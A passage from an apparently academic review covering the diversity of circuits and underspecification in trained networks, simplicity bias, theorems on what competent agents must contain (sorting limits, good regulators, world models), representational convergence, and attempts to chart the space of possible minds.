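The penalty was partly responsible for this low figure, since two circuits from searches without it shared 18.5% of their combined connections. About 64% of the parts that appear in either A or B appear in both, so the two circuits differ mainly in how those parts connect.

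With circuit A removed, the model performs no better than chance at choosing between the two names, even though 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections remain. B is therefore not simply a backup for A. Either B needs some of the connections it shares with A, or it works only when the connections outside it are switched off.

Chen and colleagues also looked for an essential core, and found three connections that achieved 86.7% accuracy on their own. Removing any one of them from the full model made almost no difference, but removing any two cut accuracy to about 31%. When they excluded all three from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the whole task, though they did find good circuits for each of the task's two word orders separately. They conclude that the core is not indispensable. This conclusion seems too strong, because a model that has to handle both word orders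 may still rely on the core.

The study found similar variety on other language tasks and in Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, though the circuits in Pythia were less accurate. The largest language models have thousands of times as many weights and may not work in the same way.

Chen and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect many circuits in large models. If a model has more possible circuits than distinguishable patterns of output, at least two circuits must produce nearly the same outputs. But this does not guarantee a second circuit even in GPT-2. Their proof divides each of GPT-2's 12 layers into 13 removable parts, for a total of 156 parts and at most 2^156 circuits. A test with 100 sentences and two candidate names for each has 200 outputs. Even if each output had only two distinguishable values, there would be 2^200 possible patterns, which is more than the number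 of circuits.

Larger models have more parts, so the guarantee should be easier to obtain, but only if the parts' effects on the output are roughly additive, as the proof assumes. For now, the safest conclusion is that finding one circuit for a task does not rule out others.

### Equal scores, unequal behaviour

All these networks did well on their tasks, but networks with equal scores can still behave differently on other inputs. The classic example involves BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of one BERT model to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of an added final layer.

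On a standard test, every copy scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two copies gave the same answer to 93.1% of the questions on average. McCoy and colleagues then tried pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, while guessing would give 50%. The worst copies had apparently learned to answer yes whenever the second sentence reused the words of the first. This shortcut gives the wrong answer to few questions on the standard test, so the test scores did not show which copies used it.

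According to a later paper, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), the weights of the copies that used grammar and those of the copies that used the shortcut lie in separate basins. This means that gradually changing the weights of one kind of copy into those of the other raises the error along the way, which does not happen between two copies of the same kind.

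*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several versions of a simpler measure on the BERT copies, and none predicted which copies would do well on the new sentences. The measure is how much a network's error increases when its weights change slightly. Some researchers had thought that networks with a smaller increase generalise better.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found the same problem in many other applications. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on the usual test. The test score is then a loose specification, and which of the permitted behaviours a model has depends on chance. For example, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger one.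 The table shows the average accuracy on ordinary and distorted photographs, with the standard deviation between copies in brackets.

| Photographs | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |

The larger model was more accurate on every kind of photograph, but its copies still varied far more in accuracy on some distorted photographs than on ordinary ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs was also a poor predictor of its accuracy on distorted ones.

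Medical systems had similar problems. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. The copies varied more on photographs from a new type of camera than on the standard test, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007). The evidence was weaker for a model that identifies skin conditions. Its copies seemed to vary unusually for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the researchers describe that analysis as exploratory.

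These models are old and small by current standards, but the bug fixes that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote show a similar gap. Many of the fixes passed the hidden tests but behaved differently from the official fix on other inputs.

Networks with similar scores can also respond differently to damage or further training. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, studied this in networks that learned modular addition with 31 numbers. In ordinary training, some units receive a much weaker learning signal than others, and these gradually fall out of use because weight decay, a separate part of the training rule, keeps shrinking all the weights. Sager and colleagues changed the training rule so that every unit in the first hidden layer received an equally strong signal.

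They estimated how many units each network used from the sizes of the units' outgoing weights, a₁, a₂ and so on. The effective number is (a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …). Four units with sizes 1, 1, 1 and 1 count as 16/4 = 4, while four with sizes 1, 1, 0 and 0 count as 4/2 = 2. Out of 256 units, the ordinary networks used about 154 and the modified ones about 254. Both kinds used the same circle-based method, and average test accuracy was 99.8% for the ordinary networks and 97.6% for the modified ones.

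When Sager and colleagues deleted units at random, the modified networks' performance fell less. The ordinary networks learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely because they had unused units available. Which network is better therefore depends on whether it later loses units or has to learn a new task, and the scores on addition don't show these differences.

### Training favours simple functions

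Training is more likely to produce some of the functions that fit its examples than others. If the examples fix 64 of the 128 rows in a seven-bit truth table, 2^64 functions remain, or about 18 billion billion. For each missing row, half of these functions output 0 and half output 1, so a function picked at random would be right on the missing rows only half the time on average, while trained networks often do much better.

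Some functions correspond to many more settings of the weights than others. For example, suppose a single unit with two input bits, a and b, outputs 1 if w₁a + w₂b + c is positive and 0 otherwise. If w₁, w₂ and c can each be 1 or −1, there are eight settings. Three of them always output 0 and one always outputs 1, so half the settings give a constant function, although only two of the 16 possible functions are constant. The other four settings each give a different function, and none gives XOR.

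Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues reported in 2018 that larger networks with random weights also strongly favour simple functions. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues measured this bias for functions of seven bits by drawing 100 million random sets of weights. They judged a function's complexity by how well its list of 128 outputs compresses, so a function whose outputs repeat 01 counts as simple.

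In a network strongly biased towards simple functions, each extra bit of complexity roughly halves the chance of getting a particular function. It also roughly doubles the number of functions at that level, so the network is about equally likely to produce a function of any complexity. Without the bias, almost every function it produced would be complex.

Mingard and colleagues then weakened the bias towards simplicity in tanh networks by drawing the starting weights from a wider range, without changing the architecture. Both versions learned 64 rows perfectly, but the one with the weaker bias made many more mistakes on the other 64 when the target function was simple. Both did badly on very complex targets. This is stronger evidence than the bias alone, because it shows that weakening the bias makes predictions worse. The researchers saw a similar pattern in networks that classified small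 sets of images, though they could not calculate all the probabilities there.

Findings about random weights may not apply to trained ones. In 2021 Mingard and colleagues compared how likely networks are to reach a given function through ordinary training with how likely random weights that fit the same examples are to produce it. The two probabilities were roughly similar for many datasets and architectures. A shared preference for simple functions may therefore help explain why separately trained networks often resemble each other.

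But the training rule matters too. Sager and colleagues trained the same architecture with several rules, using the same examples and starting weights each time. All the networks fitted the training examples, but only some went on to answer new sums correctly, so the architecture alone cannot explain why networks generalise. Mingard and colleagues accept that training can add its own biases, and they think much of the recent progress in large language models probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

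A preference for simplicity helps only when the right rule is simple, and otherwise it can favour the wrong one. For example, the BERT copies that checked for shared words had learned a simpler rule than the grammar they needed.

The bias also applies to functions, not to the mechanisms that compute them. The original and altered copying networks compute the same function, so a bias towards simple functions doesn't favour either network. But a training rule that penalises large weights would favour the original.

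## What every system with a given ability must share

A demanding specification limits how far its implementations can differ, because it excludes every design that lacks something the task requires. In a few cases, researchers have proved what all the remaining designs, including those nobody has built, have in common.

### A limit on sorting

Merge sort needs up to 17 comparisons to sort eight items. No method that relies only on comparing pairs of items can guarantee to finish in fewer than 16. Eight different items can arrive in 8! = 40,320 orders, and the method must distinguish them all because each needs a different rearrangement. A comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. That limit is 32,768 for fifteen comparisons and 65,536 for sixteen.

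Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, rounded up. For a million items, this is about 18.5 million, and merge sort's worst case is only 2.5% higher. The proof doesn't depend on loops, memory or materials, so it also applies to comparison-sorting programs that nobody has written yet.

A lower limit on the work a task requires doesn't guarantee that any design can reach it. Sorting n items by comparing pairs takes at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, rounded up. For eight items the limit is 16, and a method Lester Ford and Selmer Johnson published in 1959 reaches it. For twelve items the limit is 29, but even the best possible method needs 30.

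The limit depends not only on the specification but also on the assumption that the system gets its information by comparing items. A teacher can sort exam papers marked out of 100 without comparing any two of them, by putting each paper on one of 101 piles, one for each possible mark, and then stacking the piles in order.

### The good regulator theorem

Engineers often model a system they want to control, such as the traffic around an airport. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that such a model is necessary, and that a brain must likewise model its environment.

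In their setup, the system enters some state, the regulator responds, and the two together determine an outcome. For example, the system may be the weather, which can be cold, mild or hot. The regulator can heat a room, cool it or do nothing, and the outcome is the room's temperature. Conant and Ashby call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure predictability by the outcome's entropy, which is zero when the outcome is always the same.

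Suppose a regulator sometimes heats and sometimes cools in the same weather, producing two different temperatures. Favouring the response that leads to whichever temperature is already more common overall would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator is not optimal. An optimal regulator's responses to any one state must therefore all lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one response for each state leaves a fixed rule, which Conant and Ashby call a model of the system.

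The proof doesn't establish the claim in the title. Conant and Ashby accepted that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those regulators unnecessarily complex. The rule can also assign the same action to every state, as Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models*. In a room so well insulated that the weather makes no difference, a regulator that never does anything is optimal, and it would be odd to call it a model of the weather. The definition of success is strange too, since a regulator that always kept the room at 45 degrees would have a perfect score. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) reports complaints that "model" and "goodness" are loosely defined.

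In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) proved a replacement for the original good regulator theorem. They call an agent a good regulator if, from some set of starting states, the agent and its environment stay within acceptable limits forever, as when a thermostat keeps a room between 19 and 25 degrees. An observer can treat each internal state of any good regulator as a belief about the environment, and these beliefs change consistently as new inputs arrive. The beliefs may be trivial, however. A regulator that does nothing in an insulated room has only one, that the temperature is acceptable. Virgo and colleagues also stress that the observer attributes the beliefs, and that another observer might attribute different ones. We can therefore learn little from the theorem about what a particular regulator contains.

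### Reading a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, proved a more informative result by requiring much more of the agent. In their result, a "world model" is a set of estimates of P(s′|s, a), the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ at the next step. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that researchers also use the term for other things, including video generators and learned simulators.

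The theorem assumes a world with finitely many states, where the probabilities never change and the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees the current state, has at least two possible actions, and never chooses at random. A goal is a series of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest series.

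The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1 and the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time.

Richens and colleagues extract the model by giving the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot arm picks up a ball on 30% of its attempts. Its goal is to make ten attempts and either succeed at most r times or succeed more than r times. It has to commit to one alternative with its first action, for example by moving left or right. The table shows the chance of each alternative for several values of r.

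| r | At most r successes | More than r successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% |
| 2 | 38% | 62% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% |

An optimal robot switches from "more than r" to "at most r" when r reaches 3. This alone is enough to work out that each attempt succeeds with a probability between about 26% and 36%. If the goal involved a thousand attempts, the range would be about a tenth of a percentage point wide. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete world model.

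A less competent agent may switch too early or too late. If P is the true probability and P̂ is the estimate, Richens and colleagues prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 30%, this gives the following maximum errors, in percentage points.

| Goal depth n | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 22 | 29 | 65 |
| 101 | 7 | 9 | 20 |
| 1,001 | 2 | 3 | 6 |

Longer goals therefore require a more accurate model. Even an agent that has only a tenth of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 1,001 must contain a fairly accurate one. But the model's error may be large relative to the probability of a rare event. If an agent has at least 90% of the best possible chance of success on goals of depth 101, the maximum error for an outcome with a probability of 0.1% is about 0.47 percentage points, nearly five times the probability itself.

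The theorem does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only ever have to achieve something with their next action. Suppose such an agent's left hand picks up the ball 30% of the time and its right hand does so 20% of the time. The left hand is the best choice, but it would also be the best choice if the probabilities were 90% and 5%. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can infer any useful limits on the individual probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if the agent is optimal.

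The theorem shows that someone could calculate the world model from the agent's choices, not that the agent has a separate part for it or uses it to plan. A lookup table like Block's would contain the same model if it listed the same choices. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can use the world itself as its model. The theorem refutes him if he meant that a widely competent agent can do without the information in a world model, but it leaves open whether such an agent can work without explicitly simulating the future.

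### Extensions and objections

Several papers from 2026 weaken the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) allows agents that choose at random. An agent that tosses a coin between two opposite alternatives has at least half the best possible chance of success, but nothing can be learned from its choices. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below one half.

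Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough. For example, a robot's goal might be to either pick up the ball on its next attempt or fail several times in a row. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, the chance of three failures in a row is 34%, and the chance of four is 24%. An optimal robot would therefore choose three failures over one success, but one success over four failures. From these two choices alone, we can infer that the chance of success is between about 27.5% and 31.8%.

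The theorem holds even when the agent can't see the true state, as long as its goals refer to that state. If the goals refer only to what the agent sees, and every state looks the same, an optimal agent needs no knowledge of the world.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) proves that an agent that sees only part of its environment needs a memory to perform well, even if it only has to do so on average. Suppose a robot watches someone put a ball in one of two boxes and close both, and the ball then stays in its box 90% of the time. The closed boxes look the same wherever the ball is. A robot that remembers which box the ball went into can win 90% of bets on the ball's location, but a robot whose memory is the same in both cases can win only half. Any robot that does well on these bets must therefore distinguish the two cases in its memory, whatever form that memory takes.

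A more serious challenge is that competence may not extend to long goals. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any suboptimal agent that chooses using only its goal and the current state will fail any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. This can happen because small errors accumulate. If an agent is 99% as good as the best agent on each step, its relative chance of success is 0.99^100, or 37%, after 100 independent steps and less than 1% after 500. This doesn't contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which concerns goals up to a given depth, but it means that making the goals longer isn't enough to get an ever more accurate model of such an agent's world.

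Lu and colleagues instead certify an agent's knowledge of one action and outcome at a time. At a depth of 100, their method guarantees an error below 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the original theorem. In a maze with 625 states, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door when both were in certified places, but often moved in circles when they were in uncertified ones. But the method needs a trusted measurement of each true probability to issue a certificate. The agents also planned with explicit models estimated from experience, so the tests show that certification works but don't show that other kinds of agent develop models.

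Richens and colleagues tested agents in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the models of that world extracted from the agents were still accurate on average. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

One could also object that the theorem's goals are really questions about probability. Cifuentes notes that an agent can achieve them by moving at random after its first action, so it only needs to judge which alternative is more likely. An agent that makes enough of these judgements correctly must contain the probabilities, but that is not very surprising. Still, many ordinary tasks involve such judgements. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that can either try to repair a machine or look for an engineer. How much we can learn about a real agent from the theorem depends on how many such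 choices the agent handles well.

*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) provides some evidence that training on ordinary tasks can be enough for an agent to learn a model. Its agents learned to move a simulated two-jointed arm without building an explicit model. They trained on only four goals, all about the position of the arm's tip. Better-performing agents contained more accurate implicit models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between performance and model error. But the networks also differed in size, which may have improved both performance and model accuracy.

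### Whether representations converge

None of these theorems requires two agents to encode what they know in the same way. But in 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues at MIT proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, that as networks become larger and learn more tasks, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things, with photographs and sentences as different shadows of the same world. Huh and colleagues argued that fewer representations work for many tasks than for one, and that large networks are more likely to find a good representation and tend to learn simple solutions.

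To compare a vision model with a language model, they used captioned photographs. For each photograph, they found the ten others whose representations in the vision model were closest to its own. They did the same for its caption in the language model and counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the average share of matches, from 0 to 1.

Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to each other. Language models that predicted text better were also more similar to vision models, but the highest similarity scores were only about 0.16, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance for the 1,024 pairs of photographs and captions. This is far from a complete match, and Huh and colleagues left open whether to call it strong.

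*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores for reasons unrelated to shared structure. Depth is one cause, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 each have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to get a high score by luck. Width, the number of units in a layer, can also inflate the scores.

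Gröger and colleagues correct for this by shuffling the data. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) uses the same approach and describes the steps. The researchers randomly reassign the captions to the photographs, keep the same assignment for every layer, and again take the highest score among all the pairs of layers. Repeating this many times shows what scores the two networks can get when no real correspondence exists. A score of 0.30 would mean little if shuffled data often gave 0.28.

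After this correction, most of the apparent convergence disappeared for measures that compare the overall shape of two representations. Models of images and text still matched substantially in which items are neighbours, but not in how far apart the neighbours are. One model might place a dog, a wolf, a car and a lorry at 0, 1, 10 and 12 on a line, and another might place them at 0, 3, 30 and 31. Both place the dog next to the wolf and the car next to the lorry, but the dog and wolf are the closer pair in the first model, and the car and lorry are in the second. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighbourhoods.

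Text models may have more in common with each other than with vision models. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell translated representations from one text model into those of another without any examples of the same text represented by both models. This would hardly be possible if the representations' overall structures were unrelated. But these models learned from similar kinds of text, so the result doesn't show that every system able to handle language would share that structure. Huh and colleagues acknowledged that AI researchers' shared preferences may also have made their models alike.

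Nayebi's results help explain when convergence should happen. If two agents do almost perfectly on the same tests, and neither stores any distinction in memory that the tests don't require, then each memory state of one corresponds to exactly one memory state of the other. The second condition is demanding, because an agent can store extra details without doing any worse. Even when both conditions hold, the geometry of the states can differ. As the copying networks showed, some further pressure, such as noise in the weights, is needed to favour a particular geometry.

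### What can be inferred from ability alone

An ability proves that a system has some property only if every system with that ability has it. The properties they all share are mostly minimum requirements, such as information the system must contain or distinctions its memory must make. Even these can depend on assumptions about the design, like the one about comparisons. An ability doesn't reveal which algorithm a system uses, how it encodes its knowledge or whether it plans ahead, since systems with the same ability can differ in all these ways.

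Having an ability doesn't limit what else a system may know. Nayebi proves that even perfect performance on the prediction tests doesn't in general determine what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently. An agent may still have that information, but those tests wouldn't show it.

Failures are even harder to interpret. Suppose a robot keeps using its right hand when its left is more reliable. It may have a false estimate of the hands' reliability, or it may have the right estimate and plan badly. Lu and colleagues prove that if an agent does badly on a set of goals, it is always possible to construct a false model of the world in which the same behaviour would be competent. We therefore can't tell from the agent's choices on those goals whether it contains that false model.

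Researchers have to examine the system's internal activity to settle questions like these. They often train a second program, called a probe, to read facts about the world from a network's representations. But Richens and colleagues warn that it may be unclear whether the world model is in the network, in the probe or in both. A stronger test is to change the representation and see whether the network then acts as if the world had changed.

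## How the space of possible minds has been charted

Studying a single system shows how it works, but not how designs relate to each other or which ones are missing. Several researchers have therefore tried to chart the space of possible minds as a whole. Four questions help compare their charts: what the dimensions are, whether the distance between two points means anything, where known systems fall, and what the empty regions mean.

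### Many boundaries instead of one

In his 1984 paper, *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds*, Sloman rejected two simple pictures. One has a single boundary between things with minds and things without them. The other has a smooth continuum. Sloman thought the space contains many discontinuities, so there are many boundaries and none of them deserves to be called the boundary of mind. He wanted researchers to survey what different systems can do, and then to explain those abilities by comparing virtual machines. (A chess program is a virtual machine, because what matters about it is how the software works, not which computer runs it.)

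Yampolskiy's *The Universe of Minds* (2014) lists 15 properties that Sloman proposed for dividing the space of possible minds. They include whether a system can model others, draw logical inferences, postpone a goal, or have motives about its own motives.

Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* (2010) gives an example of a discontinuity between two kinds of system. In some animals, probably including many insects, a threat triggers the urges to fight and to flee at once, and the stronger urge wins. Sloman calls such systems proto-deliberative. A fully deliberative system can also construct and compare sequences of actions that it has not taken. A proto-deliberative robot that smells food with strength 3 on its left and strength 2 on its right goes left, even if the left path is a dead end. An engineer could adjust its sensitivity so that it goes right this time, but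 to work out that the left path is blocked, it would need extra machinery to represent steps it hasn't taken. Sloman also says there are many intermediate cases, so getting from one kind of system to the other may take several small jumps.

Sloman later set out a larger programme to chart possible designs and the requirements they might have to meet, and to describe the relations between the two. Sloman (2008), in *Varieties of Metacognition in Natural and Artificial Systems*, argues that a comparison of designs can describe their strengths and weaknesses in different conditions, as a good consumer report does, without producing a number or a ranking. For example, merge sort needs fewer comparisons than insertion sort on a reversed list but more on a list already in order, so which method is better depends on which lists matter.

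Sloman makes the same point about evolution, where a new variant tends to be better in some respects and worse in others. The requirements also change, because a species that evolves alters the niches of the species around it.

In 2010 Sloman thought that researchers still lacked the concepts for this work. Some used "reactive" only for systems with no memory, while others allowed reactive systems to have changing internal states. He was surprised to read that a purely reactive robot would be helpless if an obstacle blocked its way, since he had been teaching students for years how to make such robots go round obstacles. "Introspection" is also unclear, because even a program that checks whether two of its stored values are equal is, in a sense, examining its own state. Until researchers agree on what such terms mean, two of them can classify the same robot differently even if they agree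 on how it works.

### A number for every mind

Yampolskiy treats every mind as a program, so his approach doesn't require choosing dimensions. A program is a string of 0s and 1s, which can be read as a whole number, so each mind has its own number, assuming a computer is available to run it. Minds are therefore countable, meaning they could all go on a single numbered list, each after finitely many others.

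The list has a first entry and goes on forever. To show this, Yampolskiy imagines a mind whose favourite number is N, a copy whose favourite number is N + 1, and so on. He gets another endless series from versions of a mind that pause after every step for one nanosecond, then two, then three. Both arguments work, but like the XOR programs that flip their answer twice, the added minds are not a new kind.

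To write out the list, a computer could go through the whole numbers and keep the ones that encode minds. But if being a mind depends only on what a program computes, Rice's theorem implies that no algorithm can make that check correctly for every program. Yampolskiy suggests putting a time limit on the check. The check would then always give an answer, but the answer could be wrong. With a limit of an hour, for example, it could reject a program that does nothing intelligent until its second hour.

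Even a complete list would be a poor map, because the distance between two programs on it doesn't indicate how similar they are. Two programs with neighbouring numbers may do entirely different things, and adding a redundant step to a program can give it a distant number without changing its behaviour.

It is also unclear what counts as one mind. Yampolskiy says that a single extra fact makes two minds different, which is why identical twins have separate minds. But to check whether a copied mind is the same as the original, he proposes asking it questions that only the original could answer. Under this test, two functionally equivalent programs would count as the same mind, although they have different numbers.

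Yampolskiy expects the study of minds to highlight "the inhumanity of most possible minds", and he reproduces Eliezer Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a tiny circle on a huge map. But "most" has no fixed meaning for an infinite list. Half the numbers in the list 1, 2, 3, 4, ... are even. If we rearrange it as 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, ..., every number still appears exactly once, but only about a third of the numbers in any long stretch are even. The share of minds like ours also depends on the order of the list, unless someone gives each mind a weight. Legg and Hutter did this for environments by giving shorter programs more weight, but their weights depend on the choice of reference machine.

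Yampolskiy also concludes that people can never fully understand some minds, because those minds have more possible states than a human mind does. This follows if understanding a system requires a separate mental state for each of its states. But a child can understand how a counter with 10¹⁰⁰ digits works, even though it has far more states than any brain.

### Measuring from people

Other charts have few enough dimensions to draw. Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, published one in 2016 with two axes, human-likeness and capacity for consciousness. In *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica*, Shanahan (2024) explains that an entity has the capacity for consciousness to the extent that the many words people use for consciousness, such as "awareness", "feeling" and "attention", apply to it.

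An entity's position on this chart can therefore change as people learn more about it, even if the entity itself stays the same. Shanahan's example is the octopus. A report for the UK government listed eight neurological and behavioural criteria for sentience and found with high confidence that octopuses meet seven of them. A 2022 law then recognised them as sentient.

Language models are harder to place. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) puts a brick at the low end of both axes of the chart. A language model uses language much as people do, but in other ways it is more exotic than a bee, an octopus or a cat, all of which have bodies and share an evolutionary history with us. He places language models at the edge of the region where talk of consciousness makes sense. He considers only chatbots like those of early 2024, without tools, reasoning or memory between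 conversations. It is unclear whether a language model's point on the chart stands for the model, one conversation or one character, because Shanahan argues that a model plays a whole set of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than one fixed character.

In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) himself notes another problem with the consciousness axis: aspects of consciousness that occur together in people might occur separately in a machine, which might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. A single axis can't distinguish that machine from one that suffers but is barely aware of anything. Shanahan calls his diagram philosophically problematic and says its purpose is purely rhetorical, so distances on it shouldn't be treated as measurements. Sloman goes further and considers consciousness too ill-defined a notion to be of any scientific use. He would rather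 list the particular types of consciousness and emotion that each design makes possible, such as the joy an imaginary mathematician with no body feels at completing a proof.

Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, starts from ideals instead of axes. He defines three levels of intelligence, each of which includes the one before:

| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
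| Immediate | Choosing the best action, given one's sensations, memories and goals |
| Cumulative | Also learning throughout one's lifetime |
| Full-spectrum | Also being situated, aware, projective (able to imagine possible futures), general, affective (having feelings), purposeful, linguistic, collaborative, socialised and educated |

The space consists of these three ideals and everything that approximates them. Human intelligence is one approximation to the full-spectrum ideal. Humanlike intelligence is a compact region around human intelligence, where one model of the mind's architecture fits both people and some machines. Artificial intelligence is spread more widely, because AI systems differ in how humanlike and how general they are, how many of the abilities they cover, what kind of body they have and what technology they use. Most machine learning only approximates the cumulative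 level, because the system finishes learning before people start to use it.

In Rosenbloom's space, distance measures how far a system falls short of an ideal. It doesn't measure how similar two systems are, because they can fall equally short in quite different ways. The choice of scale also affects what the chart implies about the future. Rosenbloom doubts there is room for exponential improvement much beyond human level, because no system can be more than 100% of an ideal. If people were at 80%, the best possible system would score only a quarter higher. The gap between people and machines could be much larger on a scale of speed, which is where Yampolskiy's delayed minds differ. Rosenbloom also acknowledges that his space may be skewed, because he based the full-spectrum level largely on human intelligence.

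### Three morphospaces

Biologists have a more developed method for charting possible forms. In 1966 the palaeontologist David Raup described coiled shells with a few numbers, such as the factor by which the opening widens with each turn. He used a computer to draw shells for many combinations of these numbers, including shells that no animal has ever had. He found that real species occupy only a small part of the space of possible shells. Biologists call a chart like this a morphospace.

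In *Cognition spaces*, Solé, Seoane and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to cognition, which they define broadly as the capacity to sense, process and act on information. They draw three morphospaces, each with three dimensions.

| Morphospace | Dimensions | Some of the systems in it |
|---|---|---|
| Basal cognition | Spatial complexity, computational complexity, role of development | Bacteria, slime moulds, organoids (miniature organs grown in a laboratory), xenobots (tiny living machines built from cells) |
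| Neural cognition | Agency, computational complexity, interaction between agents | Ant colonies, honeybees, people, robots |
| Human–AI pairs | The AI's cognitive complexity, human control, depth of exchange | People using the early chatbot ELIZA, IBM's Watson or a large language model |

The systems in the first space have almost no neurons, but some of them solve problems. A slime mould is a single giant cell that spreads out as a network of tubes. On an open surface it grows irregularly, but when experimenters put it in a maze with food, it connects the food by short routes. Solé and colleagues model this as minimising the sum of ½ × (L/D) × Q² over all the tubes, where Q is the flow through a tube, L is its length and D is its conductivity. Suppose two pieces of food are joined by two tubes of equal conductivity, 1 centimetre and 2 centimetres long. The sum is lowest when the short tube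 carries two-thirds of the flow. The mould also reinforces the tubes that carry more flow, which further favours the short route.

Solé and colleagues count the mould and the maze together as a hybrid system, because the solution depends on both. This seems reasonable, but it means the same mould can have two positions on the chart, depending on whether the maze counts as part of the system.

The third space has a similar difficulty. Solé and colleagues are particularly worried about what they call the "humanbot", in which a person becomes so attached to a chatbot that they can no longer correct its influence, and the two reinforce each other's errors. They stress that this can happen to people of any cognitive ability. In the text, one dimension is how much control the person keeps, which separates a humanbot from a healthier partnership, but the chart's caption calls that dimension human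 cognitive complexity. Under the caption's definition, a clever user who keeps control and an equally clever one who has lost it could occupy the same point.

None of the three spaces has a metric, or rule for measuring distance. Solé and colleagues place systems relative to one another by judgement. One can reasonably ask whether a honeybee colony has more agency than a robot, but not whether the difference is twice that between a robot and a thermostat. The spaces also can't show what a system at an empty point would be like, because "high computational complexity, low agency" doesn't describe a particular machine. In Raup's chart, three or four numbers are enough to draw the shell at any point.

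### The agency gap

In the second space, animals range from low to high agency, but artificial systems cluster where computational complexity is high and agency is low. Solé and colleagues define agency as a system's capacity to regulate its interactions with its environment to keep itself in existence. An organism dies if it stops acting, but people can copy, pause or restart a machine with little or no permanent loss, and they choose its goals.

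Solé and colleagues also propose a formula. Let V(x, E) be the system's viability, a measure of how far it is from breaking down when it is in state x and its environment is in state E. Let π be its policy, the rule that gives the probability of each action. The expected total viability over a period T is

J(π) = the expected value of ∫ V(x, E) dt, from time 0 to T

and agency is 𝒜 = |∂J/∂π|, or how much J changes when the policy changes slightly.

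For example, let V be 1 while a cleaning robot works and 0 once its battery is dead, and let T be 10 hours. The robot makes one decision, which is whether to go to its charger when the battery runs low. With probability p it goes, and then it works for the full 10 hours. Otherwise it stops after 2 hours. So J = 10p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + 8p. Any change in p changes J by 8 times as much, so the robot's agency is 8.

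If a technician immediately replaces any battery that runs out, the robot works for 10 hours whatever it decides. J is then always 10 and the robot's agency is 0, although the robot itself hasn't changed. Agency in this sense is a relation between a design and its surroundings, so it belongs to the third part of Sloman's programme and not on a chart of designs alone. Most systems also make many decisions, each of which affects J differently, and Solé and colleagues don't specify how to combine these effects into one number. They did not use the formula to place the systems on their chart.

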